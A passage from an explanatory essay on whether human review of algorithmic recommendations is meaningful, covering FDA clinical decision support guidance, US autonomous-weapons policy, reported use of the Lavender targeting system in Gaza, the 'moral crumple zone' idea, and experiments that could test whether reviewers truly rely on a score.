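In the United States, software that advises health professionals can avoid regulation as a medical device if it meets four criteria. In *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), non-binding guidance issued on 29 January, the Food and Drug Administration explains how it interprets them. The software must not analyse medical images or signals such as heart traces. It must work from medical information such as laboratory results and clinical guidelines. It must support a professional's judgement without replacing or directing it. It must also let the professional independently review the basis for its recommendations, so that they don't rely primarily on the software.

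To meet the last criterion, the FDA recommends that developers state which patients the software is for, what data it uses, and how they built and tested the algorithm. The software should also point out missing or unexpected data about the patient, and put the most important information first. Software for urgent decisions can't pass, because a clinician probably wouldn't have time to review anything. Some of the FDA's examples differ only slightly:

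| Software | FDA doesn't enforce device rules | FDA does |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Predicts heart and circulation problems | Future risk, from weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test | Risk in the next 24 hours |
| Ranks treatments using a database of studies | Cancer drugs, with full study reports and the closest matches to the patient | Depression treatments, without either |
| Recommends a course of care for back pain | Chronic pain | Acute pain after an injury |

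Strictly speaking, software that gives one specific answer fails the test for exemption from the medical device rules, because the FDA treats it as directing the clinician. But if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria, the agency won't enforce those rules. McDermott Will & Schulte's *FDA loosens the reins* (2026) notes that the FDA's January changes allow more products onto the market without FDA review.

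The test is a sensible guide for designers, since a doctor can't check a recommendation without knowing where it came from. But the test depends on the software's design, and a doctor with twenty patients waiting might accept the top drug on the list without opening any of the studies. Such habits wouldn't normally turn advisory software into a medical device, although a lender's habits can turn a credit score into a decision. The FDA suggests that some developers may need usability testing, which could at least show whether doctors find and understand the evidence.

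### Human judgement over weapons

The US Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, reissued in January 2023, calls for weapons that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Human Rights Watch (2023) objects that the directive doesn't make clear what level is appropriate or who will decide. Some vagueness is useful, because a missile defence system with seconds to fire needs different rules from a planned air strike. But because the directive sets no minimum level of judgment, it is hard to show that anyone has violated it.

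An update to the directive is pending. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* points out that some weapons can now operate fully autonomously but count as semi-autonomous only because of doctrine and policy. In June 2026, a Senate committee finished a draft defence bill that would write the human-judgement standard into law, according to Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*. The bill would also forbid the military from using AI to plan attacks without such judgement, though NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* observes that it doesn't specify what that judgement would involve.

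The rule on planning could matter a good deal, because the current directive excludes systems that aren't weapons. Software that only recommends targets to an analyst seems to fall outside the directive, even if the analyst approves nearly all of them.

Israel, which the US directive doesn't bind, has used software of this kind in Gaza. In April 2024 the journalist Yuval Abraham published the accounts of six Israeli intelligence officers in *+972 Magazine* and *Local Call*. They described a system called Lavender that rated people in Gaza by how likely they were to be militants and at one point had marked as many as 37,000. They said the army checked a sample by hand, found the system right about 90% of the time, and then let officers adopt its lists. If that rate held for all 37,000, about 3,700 people were marked by mistake. One officer described spending about 20 seconds on each target,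 mainly to check that the person was male.

In November 2023 the Israeli military publicly said that another system, the Gospel, recommends targets, which analysts compare with their own identification. But it disputes the officers' account of Lavender, which it calls a database for cross-referencing intelligence. It denies using AI to identify militants and says analysts examine each target independently. The officers are anonymous and the military hasn't published its approval records, so outsiders can't tell how many names analysts rejected or what else they looked at. Those facts matter legally because the laws of war require attackers to do everything feasible to verify that a target is military, and confirming that somebody is male doesn't meet that requirement.

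### Blame without control

A person who approves a machine's decisions may take the blame for them without having had much control. Elish (2019) calls such a person a "moral crumple zone" because they absorb the blame and protect the technology and the company behind it, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash and protects the driver. In 2018, for example, a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona. Prosecutors didn't charge Uber, and the safety driver later pleaded guilty to endangerment. She bore some blame because she had been looking at a phone, but the software had failed to recognise the pedestrian, and Uber had disabled the car's built-in emergency braking while its own system was driving.

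*The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2022) surveyed 41 such policies and concluded that people can't do the oversight they call for, and that the policies make faulty algorithms look acceptable because officials can point to the person overseeing them. Green would require agencies to justify using an algorithm at all, show evidence that the planned oversight works, and get public approval first. The FDA's test is open to a similar objection, because a doctor who follows bad advice from software that escapes review as a device may still face a malpractice claim.

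Experiments on how often people catch bad actions strongly support Green's argument, but removing the rules would probably leave people like OQ worse off. Without Article 22, she would have had a much weaker claim to an explanation of her score, and a refused applicant who can't reach a human can't tell anyone that the data is wrong. The Austrian ruling also gives other agencies a reason to provide interviews, training and checks on their staff.

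Blame can also fall on an organisation instead of the person at the screen. PayTechLaw notes that applicants had brought their cases only against SCHUFA, and the AI Act puts its duties on developers and the organisations that use their systems. The rules seem worth keeping if the organisation has to prove that its review works and can't use an employee's click as proof.

### Evidence that a review is real

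A bank could test how strongly its loan officers draw on a score by changing the score and nothing else. It might make two copies of each of 200 past applications, one with a good score and one with a poor score, and give them at random to different officers. Suppose the officers refuse 85% of the copies with poor scores and 15% of those with good scores. A poor score alone would then raise the refusal rate by 70 percentage points, and the bank could hardly claim that the score was a minor factor. If the rates were 40% and 30%, the officers would be relying mostly on other information.

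Comparing real applicants with good scores to those with poor scores wouldn't show this, because those with poor scores may also have lower incomes. The bank would also need to mix the copies into ordinary work.

This test can't show whether the officers judge well. To find that out, the bank could plant wrong recommendations, much as the firm could plant false invoices and a hospital could use simulated patients. Lavender's approval records could partly answer the question if they included how long analysts spent on each name, what other intelligence they opened, and how often they said no.

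Courts can rule out some reviews without an experiment, such as those by people who see only the machine's output or whose managers punish delays. Correction rates are harder to interpret. If AMS advisers corrected the software less often each year, the software might be improving or the advisers might be giving up. AMS could ask them to assess a random sample of jobseekers before seeing the software's result. If they agreed with the software in 70% of those cases but in 95% of cases where they saw its result first, the software would be changing many of their decisions.
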